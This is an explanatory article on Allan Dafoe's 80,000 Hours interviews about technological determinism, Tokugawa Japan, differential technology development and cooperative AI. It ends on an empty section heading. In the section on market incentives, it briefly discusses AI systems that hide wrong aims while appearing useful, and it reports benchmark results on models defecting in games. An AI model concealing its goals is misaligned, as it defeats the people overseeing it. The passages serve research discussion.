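# Allan Dafoe's 2025 80,000 Hours interview on technological determinism and shaping AI

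## Allan Dafoe and his two interviews

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Before joining in 2021, he founded and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford. Rob Wiblin has interviewed him twice on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which covers the world's most pressing problems and how people can work on them in their careers. In the second interview, released in February 2025, Dafoe argued that new technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces societies to take them. He advised people who hope to shape AI to look for places where their efforts will last, because in many others the system roughly cancels out such efforts.

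AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that companies, states and international bodies use to steer how people build and use AI. Alignment is the more technical task of making an AI system behave as the people responsible for it intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Gemini. Dafoe calls the adjective "frontier" new and almost a term of art. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is better than humans at most tasks, which could describe a range of possible systems.

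### From Cornell to DeepMind

Dafoe's interest in AI goes back to his undergraduate years. He followed the chess computer Deep Blue's matches against Garry Kasparov and read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has a graph projecting the growth of computing power far into the future and comparing it with animal and human brains. The trend in computing power persuaded him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years, though he thought the biological comparison hugely problematic and Kurzweil's social predictions too utopian.

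He looked for a discipline in which he could study this and started a doctoral programme in science and technology studies at Cornell because the name sounded general enough. The department was a centre of social constructivism, the view that people, ideas and local circumstances determine how a technology develops and what it means. Technological determinism instead stresses that technological change is autonomous and has the power to shape society. Scholars in the department treated it as a position no serious person defended. Dafoe still wrote his master's thesis on it, with Japan's Meiji Restoration as one of the cases, and published a paper on it in 2015.

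By then he had changed fields. Dafoe's publication list includes a 2012 Berkeley dissertation on resolve, reputation and war. Wiblin seems to conflate the two degrees when he mentions, in the second interview, a thesis on determinism from the early 2010s. At Berkeley and then on the faculty at Yale, Dafoe studied why great powers and liberal states stay at peace, and whether leaders fight to protect their honour. In one paper, he and Devin Caughey used the Southern origins of some US presidents to study the effect of concern for reputation.

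Dafoe still discussed AI only at parties, and he used to end those conversations by reassuring his friends that there was still time, since machines could not yet beat people at Go, a board game with fixed rules and no hidden information. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which could beat them. Dafoe had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but he decided that he could not wait. He wrote to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI, and began to collaborate with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. GovAI developed within that institute and later became an independent non-profit.

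Dafoe's title at DeepMind has changed at least twice. *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from the Cambridge research centre CSER, lists him as leader of the company's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, the title he held at the second interview and the one the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page still gives. GovAI's *Team* page, the most recent source, lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. It has a 2026 copyright notice but no exact date. The latest title no longer includes the word "safety", but that alone is weak evidence that his duties have changed. He is also a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

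### What he believed at the first interview

Both interviews were recorded somewhat before their release. Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018) came out on 18 May 2018, but Dafoe mentions in it that he has just had lunch after his talk at Effective Altruism Global in London, which his list of talks dates to 2017. He also refers to the technology of the day as "2017 AI". His views in that interview therefore date from 2017, when GovAI had almost a dozen people and today's large language models did not exist. The gap is harder to measure for the second interview. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that his team is hiring but may have filled the posts by the time the episode goes live.

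Wiblin asked what Dafoe would tell someone who expected superintelligence to come late or never. Dafoe first argued that, as a form of insurance, a society that cannot confidently rule out a large risk should devote some research and policy effort to it. He then argued that four extreme risks would remain even without superintelligence, if progress in algorithms and chips stopped at once and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. Wiblin and Harris list these as five risks in their show notes, separating autonomous weapons from surveillance.

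One risk was mass unemployment and inequality as industry adopted existing AI. Another was a world economy of near-monopolies. A digital service costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, and each customer provides data that improves the product and attracts more customers. Dafoe reasoned that if AI services in general work this way, countries may stop trusting free trade and build national champions, as they once did in oil, cars and aircraft. He thought China was already doing so.

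His third risk was surveillance and control. Sensors and algorithms could recognise people by face or gait, identify those who might obstruct a political objective, and target them with tailored persuasion. Autonomous weapons would make this worse. He observed that many coups and authoritarian governments have failed because soldiers would not fire on citizens, and a weapon with no humans in its chain of command removes that protection.

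The last risk concerned nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers make that possible because they are hard to find. Better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor signals might reveal most of them, while hypersonic missiles give a government less time to decide whether to retaliate. All of these risks arise from what companies and governments would do with tools that work, and none requires a machine to malfunction or pursue aims of its own.

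Dafoe said that nobody knew when more advanced systems would arrive. He relied on a survey in which he, Katja Grace and others asked researchers with papers at the two leading AI conferences when machines would be better than humans at every task, a stricter standard than AGI as defined above. Individual answers ranged from very soon to a hundred years or more. Combined, they implied a probability of about 10% within ten years and about 30% within 25. Dafoe warned that experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it, and he used the figures only to show that the chance was too high to ignore.

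He also had reasons to think that progress might come suddenly. His example was the Atari game Frostbite. From 2013 to the middle of 2015 programs could barely play it, and anyone who extended the line would have predicted human-level play somewhere between 2050 and 2100. Within about a year programs had reached that level and passed it. More generally, he thought that several ingredients of AI might be lying about unused, a situation that researchers call an overhang:

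- Hardware: if the first AGI algorithm could run on a laptop, the world would already have machines for many millions of copies.
- Insight: researchers may have missed simple improvements that an automated researcher would find. Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind had just made a large gain by having a program learn the whole distribution of possible rewards where earlier ones learned only the average.
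- Data: the internet holds textbooks, histories and works on strategy, all waiting for a system that can make sense of them.

He also argued that training a system took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. So a laboratory that had just trained its first AGI might be able to use the same computers to run ten million copies.

Dafoe and his colleagues had been reading about the early nuclear age for a precedent in governing such a technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 identified the steps in nuclear production that were dangerous in themselves and proposed putting them under international control. It inspired the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that year. Dafoe thought the world almost had strong global governance of a powerful technology then. He blamed the failure largely on Stalin and the Soviet Union,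 and did not think it was a clean test of whether binding control can work.

Yet the differences he went on to list make the precedent look discouraging. Nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, whereas AI seemed likely to transform every sector of the economy, so the incentive to develop it is far greater. The 1946 scheme also relied on telling dangerous activities from harmless ones, which is hard with AI because people can often use a capable system built for one task for another.

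Dafoe was careful about the phrase "arms race". He said much of the talk was loose metaphor, since competition between Google and Facebook is not military. More serious talk of an arms race owed a great deal to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe had looked into the remark and found that Putin was speaking off the cuff at a televised event where he congratulated Russian students on their science projects. Putin went on to promise that Russia would share its AI with the world, but news agencies carried only the one sentence. Talk of a race can help start one, because a government that sees no military value in AI must still worry about a rival that does, and about the risks that rival might take as a result. Dafoe preferred the language of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, whom he quoted calling for coordination to avoid a "harmful race to the finish"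 in which developers cut corners on safety.

Much of the rest of the conversation was about recruiting people to the field, which Dafoe divided into three parts. The technical landscape covers trends in AI, its strategic properties and the difficulty of making it safe. AI politics is the study of how companies, governments and publics pursue what they see as their interests. AI governance, in the narrower sense he used here, is the study of what institutions and values people should choose if they manage to cooperate. He published a full research agenda in 2018.

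He declined to name the single most urgent problem, saying that nobody yet understood the problems well enough to rank them. He advised newcomers to find the part of the field that suited their training, and suggested case studies of international projects such as CERN, economic models of races, forecasting, institutional design and research on public opinion. "We basically need a social science of the AI revolution," he said. Economists had made a start. Political scientists mostly agreed that the subject mattered, but their preferred methods suited it badly, since no one can run an experiment on the future. He wanted researchers to choose methods that fit the question.

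At the end, Wiblin asked Dafoe whether he was optimistic. Dafoe said he was by disposition, and that people in this work probably need to be. He added that the world had been improving by almost every measure, except possibly its exposure to existential risk from advanced technology, and that warring regions had united into nations before. He conceded that it was hard to reach a confident view on rational grounds, and that he might be hopeful "just for literary reasons", because the story seemed to be heading for a difficult victory.

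### Why he left GovAI

GovAI was doing well by 2021, and early in the second interview Wiblin asked Dafoe why he had left the organization he founded to work for a company. Dafoe was already informally advising Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, on the safety, governance and strategy of AGI. His first reason for joining was that from inside he could see what decisions they faced and advise many other people too. He believed that in crises and other pivotal moments in history, a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring.

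That is surprising from a defender of technological determinism. The two positions are compatible if pivotal moments are exceptions, when competition leaves more than one course open and individuals choose among them. Dafoe evidently thinks the development of AGI is such a moment, and he called it probably the most important development in history.

His second reason was that he could strengthen leaders who deserved it. He wanted decision makers who understand the full stakes, care about safety, have the technical and organisational competence to carry out their plans, and act wisely when the facts are uncertain. He said Hassabis and Legg were extremely impressive on these counts.

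Dafoe works for the company whose leaders he is praising, and few employees would say anything else in public. Anyone who doubted the two men in 2021 would presumably have turned the job down. In his favour, he already thought well of Hassabis before taking the job, and quoted him with approval in 2017. But in explaining the move, he cites no decision that went differently because of his advice or the decision-maker's character. His praise explains his choice, but an outsider would want other evidence before sharing his opinion. His answer also doesn't address a possible downside of joining. If racing between developers is as dangerous as he said in 2017, strengthening one developer could add to the pressure on the others, however careful its leaders are.

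This objection weakens the second reason more than the first, because good advice can be useful to leaders of any character. GovAI also doesn't seem to have suffered from his departure. Dafoe says it has produced even more good work under Ben Garfinkel, and former members have moved into influential posts. Jade Leung, who helped Dafoe lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety body.

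A bet on particular leaders also depends on their staying in charge. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with more time for AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. An adviser on strategy may still influence him. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now leads the development of Gemini. Dafoe mentioned neither Kavukcuoglu nor Pichai when he described the leaders he had joined DeepMind to support.

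## Does competition force societies to adopt technology?

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that history often behaves more like an economy in equilibrium than like the sum of everyone's efforts. A push in one direction meets a counter-pressure, which may be weaker, equal or stronger. His advice about where to act depends on this claim. One of his examples is economic growth after the Second World War. The war devastated Germany and Japan, but within a decade both had returned to their prewar growth paths.

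The theory dates from 2015, when Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism*, tried to reclaim a term that other scholars mostly used to dismiss people. To show this, he searched Google Scholar for the term within three leading journals on technology and society and took the 20 highest-ranked references from each. Those 60 references can show how scholars in one field regarded the idea, but not whether it is true. Economic historians might have judged it differently.

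### Determinists and constructivists

Dafoe's definition of determinism is moderate, and some earlier writers went further. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" as a force that people merely serve. Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", roughly the demands of whatever works best, and thought that people choose only under its pressure. Social constructivists answered that anyone who studies an actual invention finds no such force, only people with interests and ideas, and many dead ends. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing visions, and nothing had settled in advance what a bicycle would look like.

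Technological determinism covers several claims, some much easier to accept than others. The mildest is technological politics, the idea that people can build their political aims into objects. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the tendency of a system to become hard to change once people have invested money in it. Americans built spread-out cities around the car and now struggle to create dense, walkable centres. Other writers emphasise unintended consequences. Farming is a plausible example, since the health of the median person probably declined for a long time after its invention, which no early farmer can have planned.

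All three start from human choices, wise or foolish. The long-run trends are harder to explain that way. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, and so steadily that people could predict chips years ahead. Archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Dafoe thinks such patterns need an explanation that doesn't depend on what any one person wanted.

Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on their distance from events. Those who study individual conversations and decisions tend to conclude that people and ideas matter, while those who compare centuries tend to find patterns that look determined. He compares this to a dispute among scientists about what moves water. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks make waves. Another, who has travelled the world, reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead.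 The others are entitled to ask how the Moon moves water, but they would be wrong to dismiss the finding just because nobody can explain it yet.

The analogy justifies taking macrohistory seriously, but it makes the historical evidence look stronger than it is. A scientist studying the Moon's effect on tides can check the tide again tomorrow on another coast. Historians have only one world to study, and its societies have copied and conquered each other for millennia, so a hundred societies that adopted the same technology are not a hundred independent observations. The mechanism is therefore more important to Dafoe's argument than it was to the Moon scientist's.

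### Military–economic adaptationism

An old argument against determinism holds that technology merely opens a door, and nobody has to walk through it. Dafoe agrees about the door and adds that military and economic competition does the pushing. He calls this theory military–economic adaptationism. It has four steps:

1. A new technology gives an advantage to any group that uses it in a certain way.
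2. At least one group does so.
3. Pressure from that group eventually reaches the others.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources to the group that has it.

Nobody has to want the result. Every group might prefer its old way of life and still end up abandoning it.

The theory leaves plenty of room for choice on a small scale. Two people can decide what to build this afternoon based only on their own ideas. If they want their invention to be everywhere, they will need money and not too much opposition from stronger groups. Dafoe describes this as layers of selection, with psychology and local circumstances at the bottom, then culture, then military and economic competition. He puts the environment at the top, because a society can outcompete all its neighbours and still exhaust the resources it lives on. In the 2015 paper, he treats constructivist theories as special cases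 of the same general account.

Wars are rare, however, and most decisions about technology involve no visible threat. Dafoe explains how competition can still shape these decisions through "vicarious selection", a term he credits to a historian of aviation. Engineers use theory and wind tunnels to rule out most bad wing designs without having to crash aeroplanes. Governments and firms likewise imagine what a rival could do to them and adapt before it happens.

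This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. A government that buys a new weapon in peacetime might be responding to competition or to an ideology of military greatness, and Dafoe concedes that a critic can describe the same behaviour either way. Walton (2019) observes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. If so, they may sometimes adopt technologies that give them no real advantage, and their rivals may copy the mistake. The result would look much like military–economic adaptationism, but the theory's first premise would be false.

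### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe wanted to separate the effects of competition from the effects of anticipating it, so he looked for a society that had resisted competitive pressure until somebody forced it to stop. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who ended a long period of civil war and governed from 1603 until the 1860s.

In Dafoe's telling, Japan once had firearms but "sort of uninvented" them. The shogunate restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top. It brought everyone who could make guns to one place and paid them not to, until the country had forgotten how. This lasted for about 200 years. Then in 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment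 to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, when a new government under the emperor set out to modernise the country and sent people abroad to collect books on the industrial arts.

The story that Japan forgot the gun is a myth. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the popular version to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians have flatly rejected it. Villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had about 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and 586 by 1836. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation nationwide. The samurai also kept their guns, turned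 marksmanship into a martial art, and wrote more than 200 scrolls about it.

Some of Dafoe's details have a basis. Galindo García describes how the shogunate in 1607 made the town of Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun production, and later paid its gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns. Production in Sakai, another centre, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer by around 1700. Innovation nearly stopped. The Japanese knew of the flintlock from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it never replaced the older matchlock. According to a text from MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure and transport, the country did not develop percussion caps or breech-loading cartridges either.

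So Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. Dafoe's argument still holds after this correction, because Perry's advantage came from steamships and modern cannon, which no number of matchlocks could have offset. But the case is a less dramatic example of human choice, because societies fall behind in a technology much more often than they deliberately give one up.

Historians also disagree about why the guns stopped improving. One explanation is that peace made better guns unnecessary, which fits Dafoe's theory well, since there is little pressure to adopt technology without competition. But the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the making and improvement of guns, and that peace was not the reason. This is closer to Dafoe's account, in which rulers made a real choice and held to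 it for generations. The two explanations overlap because the shoguns had a competitive motive for their policy. They feared the regional lords and wanted them poorly armed. They could maintain this policy only while no foreign power was able or willing to intervene. Wiblin remarked that a country on the steppes of Asia would have had much less freedom.

The decades before Perry are a good test of vicarious selection, and the result is mixed. Several Japanese thinkers saw the danger. Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan judged the defences around Edo, the shogun's capital, to be poor. But by then the shogunate was too weak to pay for rearmament, and it changed its policy only after Perry's warships arrived.

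Even then, adoption did not save the government that began it. The shogunate had to let the regional lords rearm, knowing they might become too strong to control, and they did. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, concludes that new technology and military reform helped speed the shogunate's collapse. Dafoe's fourth step treats a society as a single group that either adapts or loses, but Japan's rulers lost power even though the country adapted. That risk gives rulers a reason to resist useful technology for longer than the theory implies.

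### Secure states and paths not taken

Dafoe admits that few cases are as clear as Japan. Elsewhere, people internalise outside pressure or imitate whoever has wealth and status, so it is hard to tell what forced a change. Wiblin gave the example of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and where surely nobody designs a city or a housing policy for fear of a French invasion.

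Dafoe granted much of this. He said that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world shares more of a common culture than it did a century ago, and that both can change the higher layers of selection. But he thinks the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary can still move domestic politics almost anywhere. He gave an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which arguably suited its idea of democracy because localities controlled their own supply. Dafoe said this lasted until the Second World War, when the costs became excessive and the country moved towards a national grid.

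Dafoe seems to have the wrong war. Parliament set up a board to build the grid in 1926, and most of it was running by the mid-1930s. The First World War had already strained the old system, so his point about a crisis may still hold. But Britain made the decision in peacetime, largely because of cost. The example therefore supports the economic part of his theory better than the military part, which Wiblin doubted.

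Some technologies that looked useful never spread. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that states have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even when many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has identified about 160 candidate cases but cautioned that many need much more investigation.

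That caution matters because a case counts against Dafoe only if the abandoned technology would have given its users a real advantage. He doubts that some favourite examples meet this test. People sometimes claim that electric cars or wind power could have won decades ago with more investment, but Dafoe thinks costs and benefits usually decided such contests more than early choices did. Someone would have to estimate what each technology on Maas's list would have been worth to a rival, given what was known at the time, because neither the length of the list nor Dafoe's suspicion can settle the matter.

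In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that no principled line separates "real" technological civilisations from the rest, which would make it hard to dismiss the older cases as irrelevant to modern economies. The city of Cahokia, for instance, dominated its region without a writing system. Dafoe can't consistently exclude such cases, since his own best example is a feudal society. Maas also points out that the more advanced side sometimes loses, as when the Sea Peoples overran Bronze Age states whose technology they lacked. Anyone who looks only at the societies that lasted will tend to credit their technology with their survival.

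### Is AGI inevitable?

Dafoe applies a version of the argument to AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, long before computing power was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would have made the breakthroughs fairly soon. He infers that a discovery has a window of time in which it is likely to happen, whoever makes it.

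Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the future of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers may delay the stream, but they think it will reach the valley floor, which represents the automation of nearly all human work.

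Part of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult invented the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents, without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years of separation. These cases are decent evidence that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence that every society must use what somebody has invented, which is the question Dafoe's theory addresses.

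In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. He adds that large parts of the world never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. These examples weaken the claim that all societies follow the same path, but they don't contradict Dafoe, and the last one supports him. Dafoe expects societies to adopt a technology when a rival has it and can put pressure on them, and the Aztecs faced no such pressure from a neighbour with carts.

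Later in the essay, Barnett and colleagues limit their claim. They accept that countries can restrict a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, and that the world has so far refrained from human cloning, which they think would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. But they think nobody can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this is unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive. The objection is fair unless someone specifies the advantage beforehand, and it applies to Dafoe's first premise as well. It may be possible to specify the advantage for AI. If machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people, a country without them will fall measurably behind. Drago is less convincing when he suggests that people who believed in inevitability would not need to recruit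 engineers. People can still hasten an inevitable event, and Mechanize says openly that it wants to do so.

Another objection is that deterministic talk does harm even if it is partly true. Critics of what Dafoe calls "the AGI ideology" say that describing AGI as inevitable, with particular properties, deprives citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help activists. He says they should know where structural pressures will work against them, so that they can focus on changes that will last.

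That is good advice if his map is accurate. If it isn't, it will discourage people from attempts that would have worked, and nobody will learn that they would have. His own theory makes this a serious worry, because under vicarious selection, governments and companies act on the competition they expect. A widespread belief that rivals will build AGI whatever happens is therefore itself a reason to build it. He made a similar point about arms races in his first interview. He can consistently hold that competition is real and that talk exaggerates it, but he must then include predictions of inevitability among the causes he studies.

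Dafoe's claim that competition forces societies to adopt technology depends on three conditions: the technology gives a real advantage, some group is willing to use it, and there is enough contact for the pressure to spread. If the few countries able to build a technology all refrained and could verify that the others had too, the second condition would not be met, and his theory would not imply that anyone had to adopt it. Dafoe has reasons to think such restraint is unlikely for AI, but that is a weaker claim than "unstoppable", the word 80,000 Hours used in the episode's title.

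The title also leaves out how much time can be at stake. Tokugawa Japan avoided the military competition of its age for roughly 200 years. Eight or so generations lived in a country largely at peace, and Perry's later arrival did not change that. Even Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. A delay in AI would almost certainly be shorter, since oceans don't keep out software and the advantages may come quickly. Dafoe's theory is also strongest over centuries and weakest over the few years in which particular companies decide what to build, so it is little help in predicting whether AGI will arrive in one decade or the next.

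## What can still be steered: safety research and cooperative AI

Even if competition eventually forces societies to adopt useful technologies, people may be able to influence which ones arrive first. Differential technological development is the attempt to change that order so that protective technologies come early. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*, and Dafoe has since co-written a paper on it.

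### The seatbelt before the car

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the seatbelt may be the best example. It doesn't depend on the combustion engine, so somebody could have had it ready when cars began to spread, decades before people got it. A vaccine is a countermeasure that researchers can develop before an outbreak. Clean energy is a substitute. If wind or solar power had become cheap enough early on, countries would have invested less in fossil fuels. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Dafoe and colleagues, points out that the world already gives preference to low-emission technologies, so the approach has at least one precedent.

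The seatbelt example leaves out adoption. An early seatbelt would have saved lives only if manufacturers had fitted it and passengers had worn it. Dafoe's theory predicts that competition will spread technologies that give their users an advantage over rivals, and many safety devices do not give them one.

Dafoe also doubts that people can easily find two paths that are both viable with some effort and foresee where each one leads. Anyone who knows the next viable step in a technology could build a business on it, so two such steps that nobody is already pursuing should be rare. Foreseeing the consequences means predicting the later technologies that each path makes possible, and then their effects on society. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued, for example, that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central control and heavy security, while wind and solar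 power suit decentralised politics. But a government that had acted on this argument might have burned more coal while it waited for solar panels to become cheap. Dafoe advises asking such questions before a large investment, because changing course is harder afterwards.

### What the market would supply anyway

AI safety research is a form of differential development, since it tries to put more effort into safety than the market would. Wiblin thought it met Dafoe's conditions better than most proposals, because almost everyone wants AI systems to do what people ask. Dafoe agreed that it was a very good bet, but he also made the case against it. An assistant that ignores instructions or behaves dangerously is a bad product, so developers already have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Researchers who worried about AGI developed one of the main alignment techniques, reinforcement learning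 from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Dafoe suggested that if nobody had funded these researchers, the technique might have come two years later, when companies found they needed it.

He gave no evidence for the two years. Even if the figure is right, a lead of that length could matter very little unless a serious danger arrived before the market caught up, in which case it could matter a great deal. The work could even do harm, as Wiblin noted, because the technique made AI more useful and so may have sped up its development.

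Dafoe argues for funding work that the market will not do in time, such as research on deception. Customers notice and complain when an assistant fails openly, but a system that hid its wrong aims would look like a good product. Companies would have little commercial reason to fix it until those aims showed, which might be just when AI became powerful enough to do great harm.

Recent experiments suggest that commercial incentives have produced models that pursue the goals people give them, but that this is not enough for good outcomes when several models interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with each told to maximise its own points. In its version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the models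 played only once, all except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always defected. They did what a paying customer would want, but the average payoff was only 7% on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. When the researchers simulated users switching to the highest-scoring models, a rough stand-in for a market, the average fell to 2%.

Developers also face little public pressure to improve on this. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked through hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found only two on multi-agent systems. This evidence supports Dafoe's claim that alignment alone leaves important problems unsolved, though it doesn't show whether the market would catch a deceptive model.

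### Why alignment may not be enough

Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at solving cooperation problems among AIs, among people, and between the two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a field and divided the necessary abilities into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes this research, has found benchmarks a particularly good investment because researchers like to compete on a published measure.

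Dafoe argues that global coordination is almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome, and he illustrates this with two imagined futures. In one, researchers have solved 90% of alignment, so people can trust AI systems up to a certain scale and know not to trust them beyond it. If countries can coordinate, they can stop at that scale. In the other, researchers have solved alignment completely, but rival powers each build systems that serve only their own interests. They could still fight wars, take nuclear risks and fail to prepare for pandemics.

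The claim that coordination is sufficient assumes that countries would use it well. Dafoe imagines that a coordinated humanity would act with wisdom and prudence, and could appoint a reasonable decision maker to weigh the risks. But countries could agree and still be wrong, especially about a system that hides its aims, and so fail to use their power to stop when they should.

Cooperation can fail without any hostility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms that made sense in normal conditions interacted to cause a sudden, enormous fall in share prices. Two sellers' pricing programs once reacted to each other until an online marketplace listed a book for millions of dollars. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but a missile strike can't be undone. Wiblin worried that armed forces' AI systems might go through a whole crisis in minutes, when leaders once had days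 or weeks to think.

Wiblin also objected that today's chatbots already seem very cooperative. Dafoe replied that they are nice, which is different from being skilled at cooperation. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and keep agreements that benefit everyone involved, and a person who sends an AI to negotiate wants it to represent them faithfully rather than be generous to the other side. GPT-4o's results in *CoopEval* illustrate the difference. It cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games and had the lowest average score. It also did worst under most of the arrangements *CoopEval* tested for making cooperation safe. Its cooperation may not have come from kindness, since it sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

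### How deals fail, and how AI might rescue them

A deal can fail because each side hides what it knows or wants, fearing that the other will exploit it. It can also fail when both sides see that it is good but neither trusts the other to keep it. Dafoe and his co-authors give the example of a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. The driver would happily let the cars behind go past, but one of them might take the space. A third obstacle is indivisibility, where two people would each accept half of something that nobody can divide. The game theorist Robert Powell argued that all of these are really commitment problems, because people who could bind themselves to a fair judge's decision would have no need to fight.

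A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues let their models propose and vote on such contracts, and tested three other mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, reputations, and a mediator that could choose moves for any player who let it. They proved that each mechanism can in principle sustain full cooperation between selfish players. In practice, contracts brought the average payoff to 80% on the same scale, mediators to 70% and repeated play to 59%. With reputations, it reached only 32% when models saw a new partner's record, and 23% when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. When simulated users again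 switched to the best-scoring models, payoffs under contracts, mediators and repeated play rose to at least 99%.

This bears on another of Wiblin's objections, that commercial pressure will make AIs cooperative anyway because an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job. In these games, he is right only when the players have suitable institutions. Real negotiations are much more complicated than these games, but the results suggest that the most neglected work may be on the rules under which agents interact, more than on the agents themselves.

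When the problem is private information, Dafoe suggests putting both sides' AI delegates in a sealed box that releases only a deal or a notice that they reached none. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of such a box. For example, an idea might be worth 100 with an investor's help but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. The investor won't pay for the idea without seeing it, but after seeing it could use it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps 40, the investor gets nothing, and the other 60 is lost.

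Now suppose that each side sends an AI agent into a secure area of a computer that deletes everything unless both agents accept a deal, so the inventor's agent can safely reveal the idea. The inventor could get 40 without a deal, so the agents bargain over the other 60 and, in the paper's model, split it equally. The investor pays 70 for something worth 100, and both sides end up 30 better off.

Real hardware is not perfectly secure. If it could protect only a part of the idea worth 60, the inventor would sell that part for 42 and keep the rest, which is worth 16 without the investor's help. The inventor would then have 58 and the investor 18, so both would still do better than with no deal.

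The agents must also trust that the sealed box is secure, and current models may not. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. When the prompt only included a claim that the environment was secure, the average was 0.45. A technical check that confirmed the claim raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the models revealed less. A failed check cut the average to 0.09, and every model revealed less. The models responded to signs of danger but not reliably to proof of safety, which the sealed box depends on. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, sealed talks led to fewer and weaker alliances, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

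### The Habermas Machine

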